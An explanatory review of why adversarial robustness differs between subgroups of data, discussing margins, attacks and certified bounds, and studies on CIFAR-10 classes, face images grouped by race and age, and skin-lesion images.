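# Why adversarial robustness differs between subgroups: group size, margin, data density and label noise

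## What it means for one group to be less robust than another

Adversarial robustness is a machine learning model's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone slightly alters its input to cause a mistake. Researchers usually report it as a single average over a whole test set, which can hide differences between subgroups, the parts of the data that share an attribute such as race, sex, age or class label. A model can be equally accurate on two subgroups even though an attacker needs much smaller changes to fool it on one of them.

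Several properties of a subgroup could make it less robust than another. It may have few training examples, or its examples may be scattered, sit close to examples with a different label, or carry wrong labels. Giving every group the same share of the training data directly addresses only the first of these. Distinguishing between these explanations requires defined terms and a clear idea of what a measurement of robustness can establish.

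### Classifiers, boundaries and budgets

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph or a patient's test results, and picks one answer from a fixed list of possible answers, called classes. A training procedure adjusts the program's numerical settings until its answers match the labels on a large set of examples. The program receives a photograph as a list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per number. For a color image of 32 by 32 pixels, this space has 3,072 dimensions. The trained classifier divides the space into regions, one or more per class, and the surface where two regions meet is called a decision boundary. The boundary is flat in a linear classifier with two classes, but bends and folds in a neural network.

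The margin of an input is its distance to the nearest point at which the model's answer changes. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered enough to change the model's answer, but so slightly that a person would still give the original one. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, trace such attacks back to spam filters in 2004 and earlier. In 2013 two teams independently found an effective way to construct adversarial examples for neural networks. Attackers have since used physical objects, including printed eyeglass frames against face recognition and stickers against a road-sign classifier. Security researchers call these attacks evasion, as opposed to poisoning, in which the attacker changes the training data.

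Any statement about robustness needs a perturbation budget, which is the largest change the attacker may make, and a distance to measure it in. The two standard distances are L2 and L-infinity. L2 is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number. L-infinity is the largest change to any single number. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) illustrates the scale of L2 budgets. With brightness running from 0 to 255 and the full range counting as 1, an L2 budget of 1.0 allows the attacker to change one pixel by 255, a hundred pixels by 25, or a thousand pixels by 8. The usual L-infinity budget for small photographs is 8/255, which allows every number to change by 8 steps at once. Changing all the numbers in a 3,072-number image by that much gives an L2 distance of 1.74, so budgets in the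 two distances are not interchangeable.

The reason such small changes are enough is easiest to see in a linear classifier, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that with n numbers and weights of average size m, moving every number by ε in the damaging direction shifts the total by ε × m × n. The shift therefore grows with n, even though no single number changes by more than ε. They tested a simple linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. When they let each pixel change by up to a quarter of the range from black to white, the error rate rose to 99%.

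The choice of distance can also affect which group looks less robust. For a single flat boundary, the L2 and L-infinity margins are proportional to each other, so they rank any two groups the same way. A neural network's boundary faces different directions near different inputs, so the two distances can rank groups differently.

### Attacks give upper bounds

The margin has an exact formula for a linear classifier, but a neural network's decision boundary is too complicated for one, so researchers bound the margin from above and below.

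An attack gives an upper bound on an input's margin by searching for a change that alters the model's answer. If it succeeds with a change of length 0.8, the margin is at most 0.8. The usual summary is robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly after an attack within the budget. This figure can overestimate robustness but not underestimate it, because a stronger attack might have succeeded where this one failed. For this reason, RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models, runs the same ensemble of attacks on every entry and invites outsiders to submit stronger ones. Vassilev and colleagues describe how researchers kept publishing defenses that they had tested against weak attacks and that stronger attacks later broke.

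The most widely used defense, adversarial training, trains a model on attacked versions of its training inputs. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as two nested problems. The inner problem is to find the permitted change to each training input that most increases the loss, a numerical measure of the model's error. The outer problem is to adjust the model's settings to reduce the loss on those worst cases. Training alternates between the two. Their inner search, projected gradient descent, takes small steps in the direction that raises the loss and returns to the nearest permitted point whenever a step exceeds the budget. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes such as cat and automobile, their model kept 46% accuracy under their strongest attacks. Accuracy under attack has since risen,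 and Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, puts the most robust catalogued model at 75.28% under an L-infinity budget of 8/255, with 93.6% on unaltered images. The defense also reduces accuracy on unaltered images, which averaged 7.6 points lower across the CIFAR-10 models built for that budget than in ordinary models with the same or a closely related design.

### Certificates give lower bounds

Another approach is to prove that no change to an input below a certain size can alter the model's answer. That size is the certified radius, which can underestimate the margin but never overestimate it. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly and whose certified radius is at least that large. Correctness is a separate condition because a wrong answer can also have a large certified radius.

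Randomized smoothing is the method behind most of the certificates discussed here. It takes an existing classifier, adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the classifier on each copy and returns the majority answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, independently for every number in the input. Cohen and colleagues proved how far an attacker must move the input before the majority can change. With two classes, if the majority answer has probability p under the noise, the certified L2 radius is

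R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations from the mean below which a share p of a bell curve lies. It is 0 at p = 0.5, so an evenly split vote certifies nothing. With σ = 0.5, a majority of 0.9 gives R = 0.64 and a majority of 0.7 gives R = 0.26. The radius grows faster towards the top of the scale: going from 0.9 to 0.99 adds another 0.52.

The proof considers the worst case. Suppose we know only that the classifier gives the majority answer on a share p of the noisy copies. Of all the classifiers that fit this description, the easiest to overturn has a flat boundary directly across the attacker's path, at a distance of σ × Φ⁻¹(p). Moving the input less than that doesn't change the majority answer even for this classifier, so it can't change it for any other that fits. The bound is therefore exact when the boundary is flat, and no larger bound can be proved from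 p alone. For curved boundaries, the bound is often smaller than the true safe distance.

In practice, p is estimated from a finite number of noisy copies, so the certificate uses a statistical lower bound on p and holds only with high probability. Noise also reduces accuracy, possibly more for one group than another. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at radius 0.5 with a smoothed model that classified 67% of unaltered images correctly. At radius 2.0, their best model certified 19%.

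Comparing the robustness of two groups is harder than measuring that of one. Suppose group A keeps 70% accuracy under attack and has 50% certified accuracy at the same budget, while group B has 60% and 40%. A leads by ten points on both measures. But A's true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 50% to 70% and B's from 40% to 60%, so the true difference lies between 30 points in A's favor and 10 points in B's. A robustness gap, the difference in robust or certified accuracy between two subgroups, is therefore reliable only to the extent that the attack or certificate works equally well on both.

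Even that bracketing requires the attack and the certificate to concern the same model, and often they do not. In *Fairness Through Robustness*, Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020) attacked ordinary trained networks but certified smoothed versions of them, and they warned against reading too much into the comparison. On CIFAR-10 and two collections of face photographs, the methods agreed at least 75% of the time on whether a given subgroup was more or less robust than the rest. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, agreement was not far above the 50% expected by chance.

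### Two groups with equal accuracy

Two groups can differ in robustness even when they have the same size and accuracy. Suppose groups A and B have the same number of examples and the decision boundary is flat. Each input has a signed distance to that boundary, positive if the input is on the correct side and negative if it is on the wrong one. In group A these distances follow a bell curve with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. In group B they follow a bell curve with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5.

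The model is right whenever the signed distance is above zero. Zero lies two standard deviations below the mean in both groups, so both have 97.7% accuracy on unaltered inputs. An attacker with budget ε can also make the model misclassify every correctly classified input within ε of the boundary. The model then stays right only on the share of the group with a signed distance above ε, which is Φ((mean − ε) / standard deviation), where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve below the point z standard deviations above its mean.

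| Budget | Group A | Group B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7% | 97.7% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 93.3% | 84.1% | 9.2 |
| 1 | 84.1% | 50.0% | 34.1 |
| 2 | 50.0% | 2.3% | 47.7 |
| 3 | 15.9% | below 0.1% | 15.9 |

Two groups can have equal counts and equal accuracy but differ in robustness. The number of examples does not enter the calculation, so adding more from group B would change these figures only if retraining moved the decision boundary. The size of the gap depends heavily on the attacker's budget. As the budget increases, the gap first grows, then shrinks once the attacker can cause errors on nearly every example. A comparison at one budget can therefore make two groups look almost alike or far apart.

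Group B is more tightly packed than group A, which helps it, given its mean. With mean 1 and standard deviation 1, it would have only 84.1% accuracy before any attack and 69.1% at budget 0.5. But the tight packing also lets group B match group A's accuracy with a mean half as far from the boundary. Ordinary accuracy depends on the ratio of mean to spread, whereas the attacker's budget is an absolute distance.

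### Properties that might explain a gap

The signed distances in this example were given. In a real case we have to explain them, and we can measure only some of the factors that might explain them without a model.

There is good reason to suspect that group size, the number of a group's examples in the training data, affects robustness even where accuracy is equal. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 77 papers on how training data affects robustness, describes a proof for data made up of two bell-shaped clouds. A fixed number of examples is enough to train an accurate linear classifier, however many dimensions the data has, but an equally good robust classifier needs a number that grows with the square root of the number of dimensions. A group could therefore have enough examples for accuracy but too few for robustness.

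Spread is how far a group's features vary around their average. Data density is how closely packed its training examples are, not how many there are. A thousand photographs taken in varied light and poses may leave large empty regions between them, while fifty studio portraits would leave almost none. According to Xiong and colleagues, several research teams found adversarial examples mostly in sparse regions, where a model has few examples to guide where it places its boundary. Separation is how far apart the examples of different classes lie. It limits any defense, because no boundary can be far from both classes when they nearly touch. A group's features may also overlap with those of a larger group, whose examples then largely determine where the boundary lies.

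Label noise, meaning wrong labels in the training data, reduces robustness in a different way. A flexible model that fits every training label must assign the wrong class to a small region around each mislabeled example, which leaves correctly labeled inputs near that region with small margins. The model may still classify nearly all of those inputs correctly until someone attacks it.

One can estimate all of these properties from the data before training, some more easily than others. Counting a group's examples is trivial. Detecting wrong labels requires a more reliable source to check against, and Xiong and colleagues found no standard way to measure separation. They also observed that most papers examine one property at a time, although in practice the properties are hard to change separately. For instance, discarding a group's most unusual examples reduces its size and spread and increases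 its density.

Unlike the other candidates, margin depends on the model as well as the data. Nanda and colleagues drew a toy data set that two different boundaries both classify perfectly. With the first boundary, 70% of the round points and 30% of the crosses lie within the attacker's reach. With the second, 30% of each do, although the points are the same and so are the group sizes, density and separation. Margin also comes close to restating what it is supposed to explain, since true robust accuracy at a given budget is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly with a margin above that budget. It is therefore correct, but not very informative, to say that a group is less robust because its margins are small. The remaining question is why training left the boundary nearer to that group, which the properties of the data can partly explain.

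### Classes and demographic groups

Much of the evidence on unequal robustness compares classes, such as cats and automobiles, but fairness concerns are mostly about demographic groups, such as women and men, or people of different races. Findings about one kind of group may not hold for the other.

Classes and demographic groups differ mainly in their geometry. A class belongs on one side of a boundary, so moving the boundary between cats and dogs away from the cats gives the cats more margin and the dogs less. A demographic group usually has members on both sides. If a model sorts loan applicants into approve and refuse, moving the boundary gives more margin to the women it should approve and less to the women it should refuse, with an uncertain effect on women as a whole. The separation that matters for a class is its distance to other classes. For women as a group, it is the distance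 between the women who belong in one class and the women who belong in the other, and how far women differ from men may matter little. The training procedure also uses class labels but often has no access to race or sex.

The two kinds of gap can also be confused. Suppose robust accuracy is 80% for one class and 50% for another, with no difference between men and women within either class. If 70% of the men but only 30% of the women belong to the more robust class, robust accuracy will be 71% for men and 59% for women. This 12-point gap comes entirely from the different proportions of men and women in each class, and a researcher would have to compare men and women within each class to notice.

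The size of a robustness gap can depend on how the data are divided into groups. Nanda and colleagues fitted a simple linear model to Adience, a collection of face photographs, and found some differences in robustness between its classes but only a minor one between the sexes, using the same images and model for both comparisons.

Recent results on adversarial training point in opposite directions, though they do not contradict each other. Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, computed certified scores for each class in 17 robust CIFAR-10 models. Cat was the weakest class in 76% of the models, and models with higher overall scores tended to have a wider range between their best and worst classes. The second finding may be partly arithmetic, since a model that scores near zero on every class cannot have a wide range. Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*,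 studied models that predict income from US census records. Attacks increased the difference between men and women in how often the model predicted a high income. Adversarial training removed 85.7% of that increase for a linear model and 89.5% for a small neural network. Their measure counts predictions whether or not they are correct, so it is not a robustness gap in the sense used here, and census records are very different from photographs.

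## Face images grouped by race and sex: distance to the decision boundary

Fairness audits usually compare a model's answers across groups, for instance its accuracy on women and on men. Nanda and colleagues instead compared how close each group lies to the decision boundary, and they believed they were the first to show that groups can differ in this respect. They said a model has "robustness bias" if the members of some group lie significantly closer to the boundary, or farther from it, than everyone else.

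### From a curve to a score

The measures start from a curve. For a group P and a distance τ,

I_P(τ) = (correctly classified members of P with a margin above τ) / (all members of P)

The curve's height at τ = 0 is the group's ordinary accuracy. The curve falls as τ increases, and its height at any τ is the group's robust accuracy against a perfect attacker limited to perturbations of size τ.

To compare a group with everyone else at a single budget, Nanda and colleagues defined

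RB(P, τ) = | share of P with a margin above τ − share of non-members with a margin above τ |

where both shares count only correctly classified inputs. RB is zero when an attacker has no reason to prefer victims from inside or outside the group. Because of the absolute value, it doesn't show which side is worse off.

A third measure covers all budgets at once by comparing areas under the curves:

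σ(P) = (area under P's curve − area under the others' curve) / (area under the others' curve)

A score of −0.5 means that P's area is half that of the others, and a score of +1 means that it is twice as large. The published formula sums the other groups' curves, but a score of zero means equality only if one averages them, and the paper uses the same notation for an average elsewhere.

RB leaves out misclassified inputs, whereas I_P and σ keep them in the denominator, so lower accuracy also lowers the score. Suppose the model classifies 60 of 100 members of P correctly and 90 of 100 other people, and that the margins of the correctly classified people have the same distribution in both groups. RB is then zero at every budget, but σ(P) is 60/90 − 1, or −0.33. In general, the area under I_P equals the group's accuracy multiplied by the average margin of its correctly classified members. A negative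 score can therefore come from small margins, low accuracy or both, and σ alone does not show which. The left end of a group's curve shows its accuracy. Low accuracy could have affected the scores on the face data, where the neural networks classified only 66% to 71% of the UTKFace images and 46% to 51% of the Adience images correctly.

### Checking the estimates against exact distances

The study used two sets of object photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and two of faces, Adience and UTKFace. It grouped the CIFAR-100 images in two ways, into 100 classes and into 20 broader ones. UTKFace has about 23,700 photographs labeled by age, race and sex. The task for both face datasets was to classify people by age bracket, with eight brackets in Adience and five in UTKFace. Nanda and colleagues consider guessing age from a face a flawed task and used it only to demonstrate their measures.

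The researchers began with logistic regression, a linear classifier that computes one score per class and picks the highest. An image's margin, or distance to the decision boundary, can be calculated exactly for this model. It is the smallest value obtained by dividing the predicted class's lead in score over each other class by the length of the difference between the two classes' weight vectors. The researchers then trained five standard image networks (AlexNet, VGG19, ResNet50, DenseNet121 and SqueezeNet) and several smaller ones. They had to estimate the distances for all of these networks.

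The researchers used two attacks to get upper bounds on the distance to the decision boundary, and randomized smoothing to get lower bounds. DeepFool treats the network as if it were linear near the image, moves the image to the nearest boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the network's answer changes. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for a change to the image, balancing small L2 distance against producing a wrong answer. The sign of σ shows whether a group is more or less robust than the rest, so the researchers counted how often two methods gave the same sign.

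| Comparison | Same sign | Share |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool and exact distance | 125 of 151 | 83% |
| Carlini-Wagner and exact distance | 125 of 151 | 83% |
| Randomized smoothing and exact distance | 101 of 151 | 67% |
| DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, five networks | 708 of 755 | 94% |

Smoothing did only moderately well, since random guessing would get the sign right about half the time. Its scores were closer to the exact ones on average, with a mean difference of 0.08, compared with 0.17 for DeepFool and 0.19 for Carlini-Wagner. But the differences varied much more between groups, with a variance of 0.19, compared with 0.07 and 0.06, so smoothing gave more groups a score with the wrong sign.

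The comparison with exact distances is weaker evidence for neural networks, because those distances were available only for logistic regression. DeepFool's linear approximation is exact for logistic regression, so even 26 disagreements are more than one would expect. Some may come from groups that scored near zero, where a small error can change the sign. For the neural networks, the only comparison between attacks is the 94% agreement in the last row. Attacks that agree can still be wrong, because both will overestimate a group's margins if its nearest boundary is hard to find.

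Of the 151 groups, 130 were CIFAR classes, which have nothing to do with demographics, and 13 were age brackets. That leaves about eight for race and sex. Agreement could therefore be high over the whole set but poor on the groups that matter most for fairness.

### Race and age in UTKFace

On UTKFace, both logistic regression and the neural networks were less robust for people whom the dataset labels "black" than for the rest. Logistic regression showed no such difference for women. Every model was also less robust for the 40–60 age bracket, and more robust for the "asian" group and the 0–15 bracket. The 15–25 and 60+ brackets were more robust in some models and less robust in others. Even when a group's score had the same sign in every model, the score's magnitude varied widely.

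Nanda and colleagues concluded that robustness bias depends partly on the data and partly on the model. The results that were consistent across models are good evidence that the data matters. Logistic regression and a deep network draw very different boundaries, so if the same group is closer to the boundary in both, the most likely reason is something about that group's images. The age brackets that were closer to the boundary than others in one model but farther in another support the conclusion that the model matters too, since every model used the same data.

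But "the data" covers nearly every property that could explain a gap, including group size, density, separation and label noise. The study did not vary any of these, so it cannot separate their effects. It also scored race and age separately, so the racial gap could come partly or wholly from age differences, for example if the photographs of Asian people included more children.

Much of the pattern appeared early in training. After one pass through the training data, σ already had its final sign for 637 of 755 combinations of group and network under DeepFool, and for 621 under Carlini-Wagner. Halfway through training, the counts were 671 and 665. The five standard networks had already learned to classify ImageNet photographs before this training. A smaller network trained from scratch on UTKFace showed almost no robustness bias after one pass, when its accuracy was still close to chance.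 Nanda and colleagues took this as evidence that pretrained networks retain biases from their earlier data.

That is possible, but the comparison doesn't establish it. Pretrained networks also learn faster, so after one pass through nearly 19,000 face images they may have picked up the bias in UTKFace itself. Pretraining the same network on several different collections would separate the two explanations. Pretraining can't be the whole cause of the racial gap, because the gap also appeared in logistic regression and, by the end of training, in the network trained from scratch.

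### Training a model to equalize margins

If a model's boundary is partly responsible for a gap, a different training objective might reduce it. Nanda and colleagues added a penalty to the usual loss, equal to an estimate of RB multiplied by a chosen weight. Running an attack on every image at every step would be slow, so they approximated each margin by

d(x) ≈ |f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖

Here f(x) is the model's score, which is zero at the boundary, and ‖∇f(x)‖ is how quickly the score changes as the image changes. Dividing the score by this rate gives the distance at which the score would reach zero if the rate stayed constant.

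They retrained three networks on CIFAR-10 and three on UTKFace, where they grouped people by race. On both datasets, the groups' distributions of distances moved closer together. For a small network on CIFAR-10, for example, the margins of cat images became more like those of the other classes. They plotted these distributions but gave no numbers for how much the gap shrank or how much accuracy the networks lost. The penalty falls by the same amount whether the less robust group gains margin or the more robust group loses it, so a smaller gap does not by itself show that any group has become more robust.

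Other kinds of fairness can reduce margins. *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022) proves this for a simplified setting in which a classifier must equalize its error rates. Equalizing them pushes the boundary towards the middle of a densely populated class, but resisting attacks requires keeping the boundary away from it. Of all the valid classifiers in that setting, the fair one has the smallest average distance between the data and its boundary.

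Rivas and Frank did not find the conflict in this form when they combined adversarial training with a limit on the difference in how often men and women were predicted to have high incomes. At a middle setting, the limit roughly halved that difference under attack. The attack overturned 1.94% of a linear model's correct predictions, down from 2.37% with adversarial training alone. For a small neural network, the share fell from 3.30% to 3.03%. However, accuracy under attack, averaged equally over the two income classes, fell by 4.6 points for the linear model and 3.1 points for the neural network. The result does not contradict the proof, because the limit did not apply to error rates.

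### Inputs at the same distance

If distances to the decision boundary were known exactly, margin would explain a robustness gap almost by definition. In practice, researchers estimate these distances, and the estimates may not capture how vulnerable an input is.

Nayak, Rawal and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Approach to Measure Sample-level Adversarial Vulnerability*, argued that the number of steps an attack needs to change a network's answer does not reliably indicate an image's distance from the decision boundary. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between the two was low, and images at similar estimated distances could need very different numbers of steps. They attributed this to the attack's winding path, which can be long even when it ends close to the original image.

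How much this matters depends on what limits the attacker. Robust accuracy assumes a limit on the size of the change, and an attacker with enough computing time will find a small change however many steps the search takes. The number of steps matters when the attacker has little time or can make only a few queries before someone notices. Some of the scatter may also be measurement error, since the estimated distances are upper bounds on the true ones.

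Nayak and colleagues proposed reliance on fine detail as a second cause of vulnerability. They split each image into 32 frequency bands, from broad shapes to fine texture, and removed the bands one by one, finest first, until the predicted label changed. In an adversarially trained network, images from the most robust class, automobiles, needed an average of only 1.06 bands to keep their label, while images from the least robust class, cats, needed 9.44. The network classified 92.5% of automobiles correctly before an attack and 64.8% after it, compared with 48.3% and 16.4% of cats.

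However, removing detail also changes the image, and almost any change should flip the label sooner if the image is close to the boundary. The difference between cats and automobiles could therefore be partly a result of their margins, not a separate cause. Nayak and colleagues provide a better argument for treating detail separately, from a test that used both measures to flag untrustworthy predictions. The model was wrong on 23.5% of the images flagged using distance alone, and on 35.2% of those flagged using both distance and reliance on detail. The second measure evidently adds information about the model's ordinary mistakes, but not about which images are vulnerable to attack. Their groups were object classes, so it remains unknown whether models rely more on fine detail for some races or sexes than for others.

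### Attacks on other face and skin images

Studies of other tasks do not support a general conclusion from UTKFace that Black faces are easier to attack. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) altered photographs of ten public figures so that models that process both images and text would mistake one person for another. Attacks between two white figures, or between two South Asian ones, succeeded 62% of the time. Attacks with a Black figure as source or target succeeded at most 29% of the time. Men were easier targets than women, and attempts to pass a man off as a woman succeeded only 23% of the time. Only three of the figures were white, three Black and two South Asian, which the researchers considered too few for conclusions about race. The attack also had a different aim, so its success depends on how far an image is from the region the model assigns to one particular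 person, which may be much farther away than the nearest boundary.

The person in the photograph may also want the attack to succeed. Some privacy tools slightly alter a face image so that recognition software will not identify the person. *FairDeFace* (Moosavi Khorzooghi, Thota and colleagues, 2025), a review of such tools, cites earlier work by Rosenberg and colleagues, who found that minority groups needed larger changes than the majority for the same protection. By the definition used here, the software is more robust on minority faces, but people in those groups are worse off because they must accept more visible changes to their photographs to avoid recognition.

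Medical images have produced even less consistent results. *Measuring AI Fairness in a Continuum Maintaining Nuances* (Paxton, Aslansefat and colleagues, 2024) reports attacks on two models that classify skin lesions as cancerous or harmless. One attack, the fast gradient sign method, changes every pixel by the same small amount, in whichever direction increases the model's error. On HAM10000, a collection of skin lesion images, it changed 43.0% of a simple network's predictions from right to wrong and 24.8% of a ResNet50's. On a second collection, Fitzpatrick17K, the figures were 59.8% and 63.3%.

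Paxton and colleagues measured skin tone in two ways and got opposite answers about who was more vulnerable. When they used the average tone of each HAM10000 image, attacks on the ResNet50 succeeded more often on lighter skin, with a correlation of 0.71. When they instead compared each image's full range of tones with that of the darkest image, the correlation was −0.81, which they interpreted as greater vulnerability for darker skin. The two measures should rise together, since a lighter image is farther from the darkest one, so the reversal is hard to explain as a finding about skin. Neither measure showed a clear relationship on Fitzpatrick17K, which they attributed to the difficulty of isolating skin in those photographs. HAM10000 also contains very few dark-skinned patients. Of 1,564 test images, 1,345 fell into the lightest category, five were "brown" and eight "dark". The 80% success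 rate they report for one attack on brown skin is therefore four images out of five.

*CAMEO* (2026), a more recent study of skin diagnosis, used the same type of gradient attack. The model trained on balanced data was the most accurate on unaltered images, at 84.8%, and the least robust to small changes, with 8.5% accuracy under attack. The study gave results only for all patients together, so they do not show whether balancing the data made robustness more equal across skin tones.

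Audits of commercial face software have mostly used noise and image filters, which do not search for a model's weak points as an attacker would. Dooley (2022), in *How Technology Impacts and Compares to Humans in Socially Consequential Arenas*, found that noise and other natural distortions caused more face detection errors for people who were older, had a masculine appearance or had darker skin. In *Two-Face* (2021), an audit of systems from Amazon, Microsoft and Face++, accuracy on the original photographs differed by at most 3 points between Black and white women and men. A noise filter that had little effect on overall accuracy widened the difference to as much as 17.5 points for Face++. In age prediction, the difference was at least 10 points in every system before filtering, and the filters did not consistently widen it. For Face++, it fell by almost 11 points. The difference on unaltered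 photographs was therefore a poor predictor of how large the difference would be under noise and whether it would grow or shrink.

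## CIFAR-10: unequal robustness between classes of equal size

CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training photographs in each of its ten classes, so group size cannot explain why some classes are easier to attack than others. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) adversarially trained a ResNet18, a common image network. It classified 93% of automobiles correctly before an attack and 67% under attack, compared with 65% and 17% of cats. The researchers suggested that a face recognition system trained this way might protect some ethnic groups better than others, but they tested only classes, as did all the other studies of balanced data discussed below.

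### Ten classes before and after adversarial training

Xu and colleagues trained the same network with and without adversarial training, then attacked both versions with projected gradient descent, using an L-infinity budget of 8/255. In their per-class results, accuracy on attacked automobile images is slightly lower, at 65.7%. "Clean" accuracy is accuracy on unaltered images.

| Class | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
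|---|---|---|---|
| Automobile | 98.2% | 93.9% | 65.7% |
| Ship | 96.5% | 93.6% | 59.2% |
| Truck | 95.7% | 90.5% | 57.7% |
| Airplane | 96.0% | 88.3% | 55.1% |
| Horse | 94.8% | 90.2% | 53.0% |
| Frog | 94.9% | 87.4% | 48.5% |
| Dog | 90.0% | 73.1% | 33.6% |
| Bird | 93.6% | 76.7% | 31.6% |
| Deer | 93.9% | 79.2% | 25.3% |
| Cat | 88.7% | 65.2% | 17.3% |

The network trained in the ordinary way classified deer and horses almost equally well, but after adversarial training, robust accuracy was twice as high for horses as for deer.

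Xu and colleagues concluded that adversarial training causes the disparity, because the ordinary network showed little of it. That small disparity is partly an effect of the attack budget. At that budget, the attack always succeeded against the ordinary network, so robust accuracy was 0% on every class. Nanda and colleagues measured distances to the decision boundary instead and found differences between CIFAR-10 classes in ordinary networks.

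Whether clean accuracy became less equal depends on whether one compares absolute or relative increases in error. The error rate rose by 23.5 points for cats and 4.3 points for automobiles, but it roughly tripled for both. Some animals did worse than other classes even in relative terms, as the error rate more than tripled for birds and deer but less than doubled for ships and horses.

Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Narrowing Class-wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training*, found a similar pattern on ImageNet. Under attack, the standard deviation of error rates across classes was 4.7 points for an ordinary network and 15.8 points for an adversarially trained one. But the ordinary network misclassified 94% of the attacked images, so its error rates could not vary much between classes. On unaltered images, the standard deviation rose only from 15.7 to 17.8 points, so most of the inequality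 on these images existed before adversarial training.

### The same weak classes under different attacks

Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, measured the gap between the most and least robust classes in six datasets. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the gap was 6 points, even though overall robust accuracy was above 95%. The largest gaps were 40 to 50 points on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 (another set of object photographs) and SVHN (digits from house numbers), and 80 points on ImageNet. For CIFAR-100 and ImageNet they plotted only 12 randomly chosen classes, so the full gaps may be larger. SVHN is weaker evidence than the others because its classes differ in size. House numbers contain many more 1s than 8s, and in Xu and colleagues' SVHN results 1 was the most robust digit and 8 the least.

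On CIFAR-10, Tian and colleagues tested four versions of adversarial training against five attacks. Automobile was the most robust class and cat the least robust in all 20 combinations, with a gap of 19 to 51 points between them. In Shah and colleagues' certified scores, cats were also the least robust class in most models, and automobiles were the most robust in 10 of 17. As with the face images, a ranking this consistent across models suggests that the cause is largely in the data.

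### Why the wider class loses

Xu and colleagues proposed that classes differ in robustness because their data differ in spread. They studied a simplified problem with two equally common classes, where each input is a list of d numbers. In the narrow class, each number follows a bell curve with mean −η and standard deviation σ. In the wide class, the mean is +η and the standard deviation is Kσ, with K greater than 1.

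All d numbers are equally informative, so the best linear classifier gives them equal weight. The only remaining choice is where to put the boundary on the line that joins the centers of the two classes. Let each center lie a distance m from the midpoint of that line, and let s be the standard deviation of the narrow class along it. The fewest errors occur where the two bell curves have the same height. At any other point, a small move in one direction would remove more errors than it added. Solving for the position t of the boundary, with the midpoint at 0 and the wide class on the positive side, gives

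t = [K × √(4m² + 2(K² − 1)s² ln K) − (K² + 1)m] / (K² − 1)

An attacker who can move inputs a distance ε along the line will move each one toward the other class. This brings both centers ε closer to the midpoint and leaves the spreads unchanged, so the formula for the ordinary best boundary also gives the best boundary against this attacker, with m − ε in place of m. Xu and colleagues proved that t rises as m falls, provided the attack is too weak to push the centers past each other. Adversarial training therefore moves the boundary toward the wide class.

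Suppose the narrow class is centered at −2 with a standard deviation of 1, and the wide class is centered at +2 with a standard deviation of 2. Ordinary training puts the boundary at −0.34, and training against an attacker with a budget of 1 puts it at +0.24. The table also includes a training budget of 0.5. The test attacker has a budget of 1 in every row.

| Training budget | Clean error, narrow | Clean error, wide | Error under attack, narrow | Error under attack, wide | Average error under attack |
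|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8% | 12.1% | 25.5% | 25.1% | 25.3% |
| 0.5 | 2.8% | 14.9% | 17.9% | 29.4% | 23.7% |
| 1 | 1.3% | 18.9% | 10.8% | 35.2% | 23.0% |

Adversarial training reduces the average error under attack by cutting errors on the narrow class by more than it adds to the wide one. At the ordinary boundary, the inputs that come within the attack's reach are about twice as dense in the narrow class as in the wide class, because the narrow class has the same number of examples in half the width. Moving the boundary slightly toward the wide class therefore prevents two errors for each one it causes. The near-equality in the first row is a coincidence of the chosen numbers, but the direction of the change follows from this difference in density.

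In this example, clean error falls for the narrow class, whereas on CIFAR-10 it rose for every class. To account for the rise, Xu and colleagues extended the model with many weak features, whose averages differ so little between the classes that an attacker can reverse the difference. These features make an ordinary classifier more accurate, but a robust one has to ignore them, so both classes lose clean accuracy, and the wide class loses more.

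### Larger training budgets

The table also shows why training against a stronger attacker can widen the gap. As the training budget rises from 0 to 1, the average error under attack falls by 2.3 points, but the wide class's error rises by 10. In *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness*, Ma, Wang and Liu (2022) proved that the variance of robust accuracy between two such classes increases with the training budget, provided it does not exceed the budget used in the test. They also derived a gap for two classes of equal spread, but by symmetry that gap can arise only if one class is more common than the other, so it does not help explain CIFAR-10.

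They tested the prediction by training a ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 with four different budgets and attacking every version with a budget of 16/255.

| Training budget | Cat | Deer | Horse | Ship | Average of all ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 12.0% | 17.5% | 39.9% | 34.2% | 28.9% |
| 8/255 | 10.9% | 16.7% | 49.6% | 53.5% | 37.7% |
| 12/255 | 8.9% | 13.7% | 50.4% | 60.4% | 39.4% |
| 16/255 | 7.8% | 13.7% | 51.4% | 62.4% | 41.3% |

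Robust accuracy nearly doubled for ships but fell by a third for cats, and the standard deviation across classes rose from 11 to 20 points. Cats and deer became easier to attack even though average robustness improved, as the theory predicts for a wide class.

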